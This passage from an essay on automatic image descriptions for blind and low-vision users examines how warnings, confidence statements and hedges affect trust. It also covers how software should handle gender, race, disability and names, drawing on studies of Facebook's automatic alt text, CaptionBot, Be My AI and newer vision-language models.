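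Full sentences can also contain kinds of mistakes that a simple tag list can't. *ZINA* (2025) sorts errors in machine descriptions into objects, attributes such as colour, numbers, text, relations and facts such as the name of a place. Wrong numbers made up about 10% of the errors by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Facebook's first tag lists could also miscount people, but they never included details such as the colour of a coat or who was standing behind whom.

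Researchers have paid less attention to how much these paragraphs omit. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, gave a description three points if it had no hallucinations (things that weren't in the photo), two if it had one and one if it had more, so a description that said only "a photo taken outdoors" could get full marks.

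### How much people want to hear

At 300 words a minute, Facebook's ten-word description of the sisters takes two seconds to hear, and a 100-word paragraph takes 20. For someone browsing a feed of 50 photos, descriptions of the shorter length would take less than two minutes in total, and the longer ones almost 17.

Some blind people find long descriptions tedious. *MatplotAlt* (2025), which describes a tool for adding alt text to charts, cites research suggesting that blind and visually impaired people may prefer shorter captions because the extra information in longer ones can be repetitive and unnecessary. The tool's longer descriptions had this problem when a chart showed only a simple trend. One blind participant in Salisbury's study, told that a tweet showed a sunset, didn't need to know more about its beauty or colours.

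*Evaluation of Automated Image Descriptions for Visually Impaired Students* (2021) reports the views of three blind people with expertise in education or technology. They wanted alt text to be as short as possible so that a listener could quickly decide whether an image mattered, with a complete description available separately. Facebook offered much the same arrangement in 2021, with its short list and optional panel. The experts discussed educational figures, and MatplotAlt was designed for charts, so neither source shows how long the description of a friend's holiday photo should be. But both are consistent with Facebook users' preference for more detail on only some photos.

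Software can now write "Two women with race medals smile in front of a tree" in about as many words as a tag list, so a short default description can be a full sentence. The listener would still have no easy way to check its accuracy.

Chen and Iyer (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tried to solve this problem by comparing several machine descriptions of the same image and telling the listener where they differed. If one description says a jacket is navy and another says it is black, the listener knows not to rely on the colour. In their study, 15 blind and low-vision people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims this way as with a single description, and 14 of them preferred the comparison.

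Comparing several descriptions of the same image restores some of the advantage of a tag list, because listeners can doubt one claim without rejecting the whole description. It also takes more time, which people may accept for a medicine label or a photo they are about to post, but not for every picture in a feed. Comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the descriptions share or a detail that they all omit.

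## "Image may contain" and other warnings of error

A hedge, a few words warning that the description may be wrong, is a simpler way to show doubt than comparing several descriptions. Facebook began every automatic description with the same hedge, after trying a more informative approach.

### From percentages to "May be"

Before launching AAT, Facebook tested tags with a spoken confidence level, such as 50% or 75%. Schiller and Farivar report that people who tested the prototypes said this made the system feel "ominous or robotic" and that they believed it a little less. Facebook dropped the scores and relied on a high confidence threshold and the fixed opening "Image may contain", which it chose "to convey uncertainty" because no person had written or checked the description.

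Schiller and Farivar don't report how many testers disliked the scores, and they treat testers' lower trust in the tags as a problem to fix. But people should be less inclined to believe a tag with a score of 50%. The percentages should be judged by whether they helped people doubt the wrong tags more than the right ones, and Facebook published no results on that.

The rebuilt system of January 2021 began its descriptions with "May be" instead of "Image may contain". Facebook explained that it wanted to give people "only correct information" but that there was still "a margin for error". Although the warning itself was shorter, the full opening was often "May be an image of", which is two words longer than the old one. The new wording also made it less clear what was in doubt. "May be an image of 5 people" could mean that there might be only four people, or that the figures might be statues.

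### The skateboarder and the tennis player

Microsoft's CaptionBot included statements of confidence, which Facebook had dropped. Its captions began with phrases such as "I'm not really sure but I think it's" or "I'm 98% sure that's". MacLeod and colleagues studied how blind people responded to these warnings by asking six blind Twitter users to think aloud as they went through 14 tweets with captioned images on their own iPhones. Six captions were mostly accurate, four were correct but missed something important, and four were completely wrong. The researchers told the participants that an algorithm had written the captions, explained the confidence phrases and warned that some captions would be wrong.

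In one tweet, Hillary Clinton promised to prove wrong those who "may say our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage in front of a crowd, but the caption began "I am not really confident" and described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant, a 56-year-old woman, thought the caption would make more sense if the skateboarder were an older man, since she had seen people in their 90s do amazing things.

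She had said she trusted the captions only about 50% and normally asked her daughter about a photo before retweeting it, but she "probably would have just retweeted" this one. When she learned what it showed, she imagined her friends demanding to know whether she supported Clinton.

In the second tweet, the New York Times asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The image showed two copies of Michelangelo's *David*, one with an arm around the other, but the caption, which again began "I'm not really confident", described a person holding a tennis racquet. One man guessed that the person was a tennis player who might be gay. Another wondered what a tennis racquet had to do with the story and thought the article might be more interesting than he had expected. He was prepared for the racquet to be a badminton paddle or a beach ball, but the caption was much further from the image than that.

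Both captions had carried a warning, and both warnings were justified. Several participants commented on the warnings, so they had noticed them. One laughed at the idea that the system only *thought* a plate held pasta and broccoli. The man who was curious about the racquet called the confidence levels the least useful information he had received, since most people would know that a computer had written the captions.

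Another participant said she believed the captions anyway: "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference". Someone who rejects a caption has no description at all, while an unlikely story about a tennis player at least gives them something to connect to the tweet.

The participants disagreed about how cautious the software should be. Facebook's high threshold would have better suited the woman who had pictured an older skateboarder, because she preferred less information if it was reliable. A software developer was shaken by how wrong some captions were, but he still wanted more information, even if it might be wrong, so that he could decide for himself what to trust.

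### Testing positive and negative warnings

MacLeod's team then tested the wording of the warnings in an online experiment with 100 visually impaired Twitter users in the United States. Everyone judged the same ten tweets with the same captions, but the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of warning. The warnings stressed the chance that the caption was right (positive framing) or wrong (negative framing), either in numbers or in words.

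The two versions with numbers of a caption about a cat in a kitchen began "There's an 80% chance that's" and "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's". The versions in words had four levels. When the model's confidence was above 85%, the positive version began "I'm absolutely sure" and the negative one "There's no way I'm wrong". At 25% or less, they began "I'm only sort of confident" and "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is". The two levels in between used milder wording, such as "I'm pretty sure" and "I'm not completely sure" for 26–60%.

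Four captions fitted their tweets well and four clashed with them, including the skateboarder and the tennis racquet. The other two were in between. The average ratings were:

| Rating | Positive framing | Negative framing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in clashing captions (out of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| How much clashing captions helped people understand the image (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| How much fitting captions helped people understand the image (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

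People rated fitting captions 0.6 points more helpful than clashing ones when the framing was negative, but found both equally helpful when it was positive. MacLeod and colleagues therefore recommend wording that stresses the possibility of error. Numbers and words worked about equally well. Overall trust in the captions averaged 3.9 out of 5 and didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the warnings affected judgements of particular captions more than opinions of the system.

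These effects are small. The effect on trust in clashing captions was 0.17, and the effects on helpfulness were 0.16 and 0.12, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. If we picked one trust rating of a clashing caption at random from each framing, the positively framed caption would have the higher rating about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if framing made no difference.

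Even with negative framing, the four clashing captions scored 3.4 for helpfulness, above the middle of the scale, although all were at least partly wrong. The confidence level stated in the warning also hardly affected trust, which averaged 2.0 out of 3 for captions with high stated confidence and 1.96 for those with low.

The experiment has some weaknesses:

- The statistics treat the ratings of clashing captions as about 400 independent judgements, but they came from 100 people who each gave four. If some people are generally more trusting than others, the results are less certain than the tests suggest.
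- Some pairs of warnings differed in strength as well as framing. "I have absolutely no idea" expresses much more doubt than "I'm only sort of confident", and three of the four clashing captions were at that lowest level. Blunt wording may explain part of the effect.
- There was no group without a warning, and no group heard "Image may contain". The experiment can show that one kind of warning works better than another, but not how much either kind improves on Facebook's wording or on silence.

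A caption can also fit its tweet and still be wrong. One tweet invited people to share wildlife photos, and its caption described a bear swimming, but the photo showed two otters. Another caption, with a stated confidence of 94%, mentioned broccoli on a plate of pasta with pesto and basil. Negative framing made people find captions like these slightly more helpful. It seems to have encouraged them to rely on context, which is useful only when the context reveals the mistake.

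The caption on a tweet about an alligator interrupting a round of golf described a horse in a green field, and the mismatch revealed the mistake. But the software's confidence in the horse was 98%, so people who got the negatively framed warning in words heard "There's no way I'm wrong about this."

### Why the same warning for every tag tells listeners little

A fixed hedge can make listeners more cautious, but it can't help them decide which tags to doubt. Some of Facebook's concepts had a precision of 0.99 in 2016, while others may have been close to the minimum of 0.8. If 100 tags were split evenly between those two levels, an average of 10.5 would be wrong, and ten of those would be among the less reliable 50.

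If a listener has a friend who will check 50 tags, and only the less reliable tags are hedged, the friend can check those and would find ten of the mistakes. With "Image may contain" in front of every tag, the listener would have to pick tags at random, and the friend would find about five.

Repetition is another problem. Someone who browses 50 photos hears the warning 50 times, and may stop paying attention long before the end. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly this happens with AAT. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment that tested a permanent warning in another setting, where 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images with AI advice. The warning was one of three measures that reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but the measures generally didn't make people better at following good advice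 and ignoring bad advice.

### Warnings don't cover omissions

"Image may contain" warns readers that the software may have named something wrongly, but not that it may have left something out. AAT described the leaping dolphin as "Image may contain ocean", which cast doubt on the ocean, though it was there, and gave no hint of the dolphin.

When a company raises the threshold to avoid false tags, a warning about false tags covers a smaller share of the errors. In the earlier boat example, the warning would cover half the errors at a threshold of 0.5, but only two out of 64 at 0.9.

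Warning people about errors may even distract them from omissions. In the Twitter experiment, when the stated confidence was low, people who got negative framing were more satisfied with the amount of detail in the captions (2.0 out of 3, compared with 1.8). MacLeod and colleagues wanted people to suspect that a strange caption was wrong, rather than assume it had left out a detail that would make sense of it. That is the right reaction when a caption mentions a skateboarder who isn't in the image, but it would be the wrong one to a caption like "ocean", which is correct but incomplete.

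Adding "among other things" to every description wouldn't help much, because it would be true of almost any photo. It would be more useful to mention something the software almost included. In the charity run photo, the software's confidence that there was a dog fell just below the threshold, so the description could have ended with "possibly a dog". The medals couldn't have been added this way, because they weren't in the software's vocabulary. The optional panel that Facebook added in 2021 could list things missing from the default description, but listeners would open the panel only if they already wanted more detail about the photo.

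Microsoft acknowledges on its support site that AI-generated descriptions in Office can be "incomplete, overly general, or imprecise", but the comment that Office may add to the alt text covers mistakes and not omissions: "AI-generated content may be incorrect."

Microsoft tells authors to review the description and delete this comment. Microsoft's *Everything you need to know to write effective alt text* gives the same advice about another comment, "Description generated with high confidence". The advice makes sense if the author has checked the text. But an author in a hurry could delete the warning without checking, and a colleague using a screen reader would then have no sign that software wrote the description. A warning left in by accident can be more informative than Facebook's hedge, because it suggests that nobody reviewed that description.

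### The case for a short, fixed hedge

At 300 words a minute, "Image may contain" takes a little over half a second to hear. "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's" takes about two seconds, as long as Facebook's whole description of the sisters at the charity run takes. Over 50 photos, the longer warning would take more than a minute and a half.

The fixed hedge is also accurate, since any of the descriptions might be wrong. Regular users can tell from it that the text was written by software and not by the friend who took the photo, which is useful to know. It also doesn't depend on an accurate confidence score. The horse on the golf course shows how misleading a confidently worded warning can be when that score is wrong.

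When only some descriptions contain hedges, people can take the absence of one as a sign of accuracy. A participant in Chen and Iyer's study considered the description of a chart of references to alcohol on Taylor Swift's albums very reliable because it didn't contain words such as "perhaps" or "there may be". But it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Facebook's descriptions can't mislead people in this way if they all begin with the same warning.

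These are good reasons to prefer a fixed hedge to a misleading score, but weaker reasons to prefer it to a score that tracks the software's mistakes. The choice therefore depends on whether newer systems can produce such a score.

### Can newer models tell when they are wrong?

Multimodal language models can express doubt in ordinary sentences, and users can ask them how sure they are, but the answers aren't necessarily informative. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2-VL, under 19 conditions that included poor lighting and other damage to the image. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all of them. In very low light, it was 0.87, although the model was right only 22% of the time.

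If a blind person asked this model how confident it was, the answer would be nearly the same number every time. It would sound like a measurement but work like a fixed hedge. This matters because photos taken by blind people are often dark or blurry.

Rewording the question doesn't seem to make a model's stated confidence more reliable. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested three ways of asking two small models for their confidence, including one that told them to give a low number if the image was too unclear. The wording raised or lowered the stated confidence but never made it follow the models' accuracy, though larger models may do better.

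The researchers also calculated the same Qwen2-VL model's confidence from its internal scores, which did help separate right answers from wrong ones. When they compared a right answer with a wrong one from the same condition, the right answer had the higher score between 82% and 99% of the time. An app with access to these scores could warn users about particular answers, but apps that use another company's model often don't have that access.

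Some assistants decline to answer, which is the strongest way to express doubt. In the diary study *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. It declined 10.8% of their requests and answered 22.2% incorrectly. Some refusals were about private information such as names and addresses, and had little to do with uncertainty. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5.

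### Do better warnings improve people's judgement?

A warning can make people trust an answer less without making them better at spotting mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured both effects. In the study, 210 members of the public read exchanges about placing puzzle pieces and judged, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether the replies were correct.

Participants gave right and wrong answers almost identical ratings when the replies were generic. When the replies were hedged, they rated right answers 27.7 points higher than wrong ones, about the same gap as when they could see the puzzle board. Replies in the "self-hedged" condition sounded just as doubtful, but the gap was only 8.8 points. Doubtful wording helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones only when it was attached to the wrong ones.

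More precise warnings can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of showing a language model's uncertainty to general users. Marking uncertainty at roughly the level of individual words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Marking uncertain relationships between pieces of information led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt the system had already checked the information. If blind users react the same way, putting a percentage on every tag could make them less careful.

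The best evidence from blind users is still Chen and Iyer's test, in which the software pointed out disagreements between nine descriptions of the same image. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, participants flagged 23 claims in single descriptions, of which 18 (78%) were wrong or impossible to verify from the image. With the comparison, they flagged 104 and were right about 91 (88%), so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything.

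Part of the increase in number is unsurprising, because nine descriptions contain more mistakes than a single description does. Comparing the descriptions also caused some false alarms. One participant distrusted a correct detail about Romania on a map because it appeared in only some of the models' descriptions.

The participants disagreed about how the software should show agreement. Five liked hearing which models supported a claim, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indicator and only two preferred phrases such as "moderately supported", which others found ambiguous or confusing. Facebook's testers had disliked confidence scores in 2016, but those percentages measured one system's confidence. The percentages in the newer test showed how many descriptions agreed, which may be easier to understand.

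People may also dislike the warnings that help them most. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites research in which crowd workers gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on AI. If the same is true of blind users, Facebook took a risk when it dropped confidence scores because testers found them unpleasant. But useful warnings can also be popular, since nearly all of Chen and Iyer's participants preferred seeing the disagreements.

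Exploring an image by touch can sometimes work better than a verbal warning. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes earlier research on ImageExplorer, a system that let blind people explore an image by touch in several layers. Its users became more sceptical of AI errors than people who only read captions.

These warnings don't necessarily explain why an answer might be wrong. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people and found that they often blamed their own photography for a model's mistakes. One called it "garbage in, garbage out". The researchers propose that assistants point out problems with the image, but they haven't tested this with users. Users would know to take another photo if told "The label is out of focus", but after "I may be wrong" they might keep retaking a good one.

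## Whether to state gender, race and names

AAT described the two sisters in the charity run photo as "two people". A sighted friend would see two women and probably know their names. Facebook had chosen to leave out details like these, even if its software could have got them right.

### Facebook's rules for describing people

Facebook kept "woman", "man", "girl" and "boy" out of AAT's vocabulary. Its reason, quoted by Hanley and colleagues from *Automatic Alt-text*, was that gender is "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than what a photo may show. It also left out "young" but accepted "baby" and "child". This distinction has some basis, since most people would agree on whether a photo shows a baby, but there is no agreed age at which someone stops being young.

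Facebook also accepted "beard" and "jewelry", which many listeners will treat as clues to gender. Someone who hears "one person, beard" will almost certainly picture a man, but the description of a clean-shaven man may give no hint of his gender.

Facebook did allow a few sensitive concepts, but for these it raised its usual requirement of 80% to as much as 98%. The company's paper didn't mention race, but a representative told a journalist that AAT would need much higher confidence in cases involving race. It's unclear whether AAT ever stated anyone's race.

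Even 98% accuracy would be weak protection for some people. Suppose Facebook had allowed the labels "man" and "woman", and the software had labelled 1,000 people, 20 of whom were non-binary (neither simply male nor simply female). If it labelled everyone else correctly, it would be 98% accurate but wrong about every non-binary person.

The person who posted the photo could often have settled the question. Facebook considered letting posters check the tags before blind users heard them. It worried that this would make blind users feel indebted and would give posters a lot of work, much of it on photos that no screen reader user would ever reach.

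### Different rules at other companies

In 2020 Google's Cloud Vision, a service that labels images for other developers' software, began returning "person" instead of "man" or "woman", on the grounds that nobody can infer a person's gender from their appearance. In April 2021 Amazon's similar service, Rekognition, still classified faces as male or female. According to Hanley and colleagues, Microsoft's captions seemed to include gender only in some cases.

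Microsoft's Seeing AI app sometimes guessed both gender and age. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) found that many blind people treated these guesses as entertainment and laughed about them with friends. One of their interviewees, Creo, is neither a man nor a woman. Seeing AI had sometimes described Creo as a happy 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a happy 50-year-old man, which Creo found funny but also frustrating.

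In 2021, a blind person who ran the same portrait through several companies' software could have heard "person", "woman" or "man", depending as much on each company's policy as on the picture.

### Accuracy, visibility and relevance

Hanley and colleagues separate three reasons for hesitating to describe someone in a particular way:

- The software may be wrong.
- The category may have no fixed boundaries, or may be something that a photo can't show.
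- The detail may not matter in this photo or to this listener.

They use the tag "wheelchair" to show why a company has to consider each of these separately. A model can probably recognise most wheelchairs, so accuracy isn't a serious obstacle. A wheelchair is also a visible object with fairly clear boundaries, which makes it an easier case than "woman", "young" or "Asian". But it still may not be worth mentioning, because although it is sometimes essential to the meaning of a photo, mentioning it can also draw attention to a person's disability for no good reason.

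A woman who has used a wheelchair for years might post two photos of herself, one blowing out the candles on a birthday cake and the other at the bottom of the steps to a restaurant she can't enter. The wheelchair is incidental to the first photo but central to the second. AAT would apply the same rule to both, because Facebook chose its vocabulary for all photos at once.

This analysis shows that Facebook's 98% requirement could achieve little. A higher threshold reduces the software's errors, but it can't make gender visible or help the software determine whether gender matters. The ban on gender words deals with the visibility problem, but it also applies to photos where the poster has stated the person's gender in the caption and to photos where gender is central, such as one showing one of the first women to join a fire crew.

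"Wheelchair" is also a much safer tag than "disabled", since many disabilities aren't visible and software that looks for signs of them may report some that aren't there. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a photo of a woman in military uniform in front of an aeroplane. One model described her as possibly having a vision impairment and her rigid posture as helping her balance, although nothing in the photo supported this. The prompt had apparently introduced the idea of a disability, so the example doesn't show how often models would do this unprompted.

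### How two museums describe people

Museums faced these questions before social platforms did, and some have published their answers. Hanley and colleagues compare Facebook's rules with the guidelines of the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York and the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago, where people write the descriptions.

| Detail | Facebook's AAT | Cooper Hewitt | Chicago museum |
|---|---|---|---|
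| Gender | Never | If "clearly performed and/or verifiable" | If needed to understand the content, and "clearly evident and verifiable" |
| Race or ethnicity | Only at very high confidence, according to a representative | If known and verified | If obvious and known |
| Skin tone | No public rule | If clearly visible, using the terms for emoji | If clearly visible and important to the content |
| Age | "Baby" and "child", but not "young" | A range of terms from "baby" to "older person" | A similar range |
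| Disability | No public rule | Describe physical disabilities | No rule |
| Names | Only with face recognition, from 2017 to 2021 | Recognisable people, along with their appearance | Recognisable figures |

Cooper Hewitt starts from the opposite assumption to Facebook's. In its guidelines, the museum warns that "political correctness" can lead writers to withhold information, and gives the general rule that if the writer can see something, "it should be shared with those who cannot see it". Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both museums, worries that avoiding difficult subjects leads to "implicit censorship". He would describe a person's visible skin colour but not their ethnicity, which a viewer can only infer.

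The museums sometimes go beyond what is visible. The "and/or" in Cooper Hewitt's guidelines allows a writer to state a gender that someone clearly performs but nobody has verified, and the examples in the guidelines use gender throughout. When the writer doesn't know a person's gender, the museum prefers "person" and a description of features. One example describes a person in a halter top looking over a bare shoulder at another person, who is pushing back their long hair.

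Museums can follow more careful rules than Facebook can. The Chicago museum has about 2,500 works, and a curator can research a portrait or perhaps ask the person in it. Facebook has to describe a constant stream of new photos immediately. The people in Facebook photos are also often users of the site, so they or their friends may see the description.

But the basic objection still applies when people write the descriptions. A museum can also give someone a gender or race that they would reject, though probably less often than software would, and a conscientious writer can admit to being unsure.

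### Interviews with 25 screen reader users

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who needed descriptions to learn what others looked like but also belonged to groups that software often misidentifies. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, and 11 were non-binary, transgender or otherwise not cisgender, meaning they did not identify with the gender they were assigned at birth. Three belonged to both groups.

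24 of the 25 participants thought concrete visual details were more appropriate than identity labels when the writer doesn't know how someone identifies. The writer could mention skin tone and hairstyle without assuming a race, clothing and accessories without assuming a gender, and a white cane without assuming a disability.

The participants still wanted to be described with identity terms, but always the ones they used for themselves. They thought a writer should ask the person or check the gender on their profile when possible. In the paper's example, a photo shows someone walking down a street with a cane. A writer who knows the person's preferences could call them "a Black, disabled, non-binary person", and one who doesn't could use "a person with darker skin". For an audience of friends, the name Leila might be enough.

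The participants wanted to hear about other people's appearance much more often than they described their own. Of the 22 who posted photos at least monthly, only three regularly mentioned their race, gender and disabilities to people they knew, and not every time. Most assumed that their friends already knew what they looked like. More participants would include these details in a public post or when speaking about their identity.

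Bennett's team recruited people through the leaders of activist groups, and acknowledges that these participants were probably more comfortable discussing identity, and more aware of biased software, than most blind people. The questions about AI were also largely hypothetical, since few systems described race, gender or disability at the time. The 24 votes for appearance are therefore good evidence of what this group considered respectful, but weaker evidence of which descriptions blind people in general would find most useful. Hanley and colleagues cite other research in which blind and low-vision people wanted to know the gender, race and physical appearance of people on social networks.

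### Whether blind people should get the same clues

Tracey, one of Bennett's interviewees, wanted people described more fully and argued for being "given comparable information" to the clues sighted people get from a photo. Leaving this information out may also encourage the belief that blind people don't need it or never judge anyone by it. Eleven participants often wondered what people looked like, and nearly all of them were embarrassed to ask.

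Not knowing someone's gender or race caused practical problems. Blue, a Black deafblind man, disagreed online with a Black activist without knowing she was a woman, and she told him that he was talking to a woman in a typically male way. Sophie, who is Indian, learned that a colleague was Black only from a passing remark about pay, and regretted missing the conversations they could have had earlier. Kai posted a photo to introduce herself to a large training group and was soon invited to its group for people of colour. The others had recognised her as a person of colour from her photo, but she couldn't identify them in the same way.

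Leaving out race and gender can also mislead. Some participants thought that people assume everyone is white, cisgender and non-disabled unless told otherwise. If they are right, an accurate description that uses only the word "person" will often give listeners a false picture.

Mentioning race only for some people would reinforce that assumption. *VisBias* (2025) compared the words several models used for different groups with those they used for white men. "Asian" was among the most distinctive words in descriptions of Asian people by GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not by GPT-4o. Models therefore differ in how readily they mention race, but to show a double standard, we would also need to know how often each model called white men white.

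The main objection to Tracey's argument is that software will describe some people wrongly, a point Tracey also made. Tracey dreaded correcting the description after every upload to Facebook to avoid being misgendered, and called this "one more microaggression" from technology that was supposed to help. Nineteen of the 25 participants knew that other people had misrepresented them. Nine of the 11 who were not cisgender said this had seriously affected them, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. An error rate that counts all mistakes equally would not show this difference.

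Blind listeners may also find these mistakes hard to correct. Sincere pointed out that a blind person forms their first image of a photo from the software's description. If that image turns out to be wrong, they have to unlearn it and keep comparing the two versions.

Even an accurate description can give a detail too much weight. In a photo of someone with a new bicycle, a sighted person may notice the owner's race while looking mainly at the bicycle, but a listener who hears the race first may assume it is the point of the photo. Sophie worried about this emphasis, and others worried that constant mentions of race and gender would encourage prejudice among blind people.

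All but one of the participants thought people in photos should control how AI describes them and be able to opt in or out of the analysis. Some had told only certain friends about their gender and wanted to choose who would hear which description. One participant, Yvonne, feared that if describing appearance became the norm, minorities would come under pressure to disclose more than they wanted to.

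When the interviewers asked participants to weigh access against the risk of misrepresentation, six still supported releasing AI descriptions of appearance, including Parker, who favoured "something rather than nothing" even if some identities were wrong. Nine wanted companies to wait but hoped that better design could make a later release acceptable. The other ten doubted that such descriptions were appropriate, given how much discrimination there was in society.

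Bennett and colleagues advised against using AI to describe people's appearance for now and proposed using software to help people write respectful descriptions instead. Their proposal would prevent many errors, but it wouldn't help with the great majority of photos, because the people who post them don't write descriptions.

### The limits of describing only what is visible

Describing a person's appearance seems like a good compromise, because it gives blind people some of the evidence and lets them draw their own conclusions. Hanley and colleagues add that a listener's guess about someone's gender stays private, while a label from Facebook is a statement others can read. They also think it would be paternalistic to withhold every visible detail that might suggest a gender.

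Even when alt text doesn't state a person's gender, the company's choice of details strongly influences what the listener concludes. Sighted people use many subtle cues at once, often without being able to name them. Software will mention only a few obvious ones, so listeners will give each too much weight. A listener who hears "person" and "red nail polish" may decide from the nail polish alone that the person is a woman. "Person, long hair" suggests something different from "person, long hair, guitar".

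Hoang, one of Bennett's interviewees, asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived colour. Others feared that "light" and "dark" would add to prejudice based on skin shade. Some non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to recognise them by stating their gender correctly, which words about appearance can't do. Two people objected to describing appearance instead of identity because they thought sighted writers should share any assumptions they had made about who someone is.

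Newer software often does state its assumptions about people. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports on interviews with 14 blind and low-vision users of Be My AI, an app that describes photos on request. The app gave people's gender, age and sometimes ethnicity. One participant enjoyed learning that a friend was East Asian, because "as a blind person, you don't know that all the time". Three others had noticed mistakes about gender, in one case apparently because a woman's ponytail was hidden and her hair looked short.

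Another participant objected to describing someone with grey hair as "an old woman" and suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead. This wording is more factual about age but still assumes gender. Most of Bennett's interviewees would presumably have preferred "a person with grey hair".

Be My AI described one short-haired woman only as "a person". Because the app usually uses "man" or "woman", the neutral word can suggest that someone's gender is hard to read. AAT's "two people" didn't suggest this, because AAT never stated anyone's gender.

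### Names, added and then removed

A name can avoid many of these problems. A friend who hears the sisters' names already knows their gender, and probably their race and what they look like. Face recognition was one of the most requested features in Facebook's early research, and Schiller and Farivar found that people mostly cared about who was in a photo and what those in it were doing. Facebook considered face recognition good enough, but at first left it out of AAT because of concerns about the privacy of the people in the photos.

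This caution frustrated Matt King, Facebook's blind accessibility engineer. He argued that if everyone else could see that a picture showed Donald Trump, he should be able to know it too. His argument is strong for public figures but weaker for a stranger in the background whom sighted viewers can't identify either.

In December 2017, according to Desai, Facebook launched a face recognition tool that told screen reader users who was in the photos in their News Feed, even if those people hadn't been tagged. The tool compared faces with stored templates, which are numerical records of a face's features, and named only people who had opted in.

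Four years later, on 2 November 2021, Facebook announced that it was greatly reducing its use of face recognition and deleting the face templates. AAT could still report that a photo contained a person, but it would no longer name them, even if they had agreed to be named and their blind friends had come to rely on it. Those friends had to go back to using captions, manual tags and comments to identify people, while sighted users could still recognise people they knew.

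Hanley and colleagues point out that names help only if the listener knows the person, and that even a close friend may want to hear about a new hair colour. People might also feel pressured to opt in to face recognition to avoid getting a worse description or letting down a blind friend.

Hanley and colleagues also discuss using face recognition to find what people have said about themselves, such as the gender on their Facebook profile. Several of Bennett's interviewees similarly suggested that people could choose to let a platform add their pronouns to descriptions. This would replace the software's guess about gender with the person's own statement. It would still depend on recognising the right face, and it would need privacy settings for people who are open about their gender only with some friends.

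### Faces and identity in 2026

Meta has been considering face recognition again, this time for its smart glasses. In June 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) summarised a WIRED investigation that had found code for a feature called NameTag in the glasses' companion app. The feature didn't appear to be switched on, and Meta said that it was only exploring the technology. *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026) reported that the company had removed the code within days. In July Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that it was still considering the idea and said that blind people's top request was to know "who's in the room with me", according to *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026). Bosworth has a commercial interest in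 the glasses, but the request he described matches what blind users told Facebook a decade earlier. He said that the aim was to identify people the wearer knows, without a central database of faces. Unlike AAT, though, glasses will often film people who have no Facebook account and have never had a chance to opt in.

Withholding names wouldn't resolve what assistants should disclose, because they can describe much else about a person. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) cites a survey of 128 visually impaired people and 136 sighted bystanders about what these assistants should reveal. The visually impaired people most wanted to know about expressions, gestures and activities, which help them take part in social situations. Bystanders were least willing to share these details, especially with smart glasses. Both groups worried that software would misread people's actions or intentions.

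## Accurate descriptions that miss the point of a picture

Leaving out a name can remove most of a photo's meaning. In 2017 the artist Lior Zalmanson held an exhibition called *Image May Contain*, which presented famous photographs through Facebook's automatic descriptions. One photograph, which showed President John F. Kennedy's car just before his assassination in Dallas in 1963, was described as "Ten people, car".

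The description correctly identified people and a car, but someone who heard only that would probably picture an ordinary drive and have no reason to ask who was in the car or what year it was. Chancey Fleet, the blind technology educator who called AAT "famously useless", said such descriptions were "stripped of valence", or emotional force.

Zalmanson had explored similar questions in a 2014 video work about YouTube's automatic captions. *Excess Ability*, a Buffalo AKG Art Museum page about that work, quotes him on recognition algorithms: "What does the algorithm understand? And what does it miss?"

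Whether a short description misses the point depends on the picture. Another art project, *Seeing Like a Computer*, paired photos from Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook page with their automatic descriptions, such as "one person, smiling". The art bookseller Printed Matter thinks these fragments suit Zuckerberg's optimistic public image. If a photo is mainly meant to show a cheerful executive, "one person, smiling" comes close to the point. A similar description of the photo of Kennedy's car would miss it entirely.

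### Why listeners imagine something ordinary

When friends describe a photo, they usually mention anything remarkable, so if a friend mentions only some people and a car, we can reasonably conclude that nothing much was happening. A tag list doesn't support that conclusion, because the software may have no tag for the remarkable part.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 photos of people with a car show something dramatic, such as a crash, and a friend describing the photos would mention it for 19 of those 20. If the friend mentions only people and a car, the photo is one of the 980 ordinary ones or the one dramatic photo whose drama the friend left out, so the chance of drama is about 0.1%. Software with no tag for drama would describe all 1,000 photos the same way, so the chance is still 2%. A listener who interprets the software's description as they would a friend's will underestimate the chance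 of drama by a factor of about 20.

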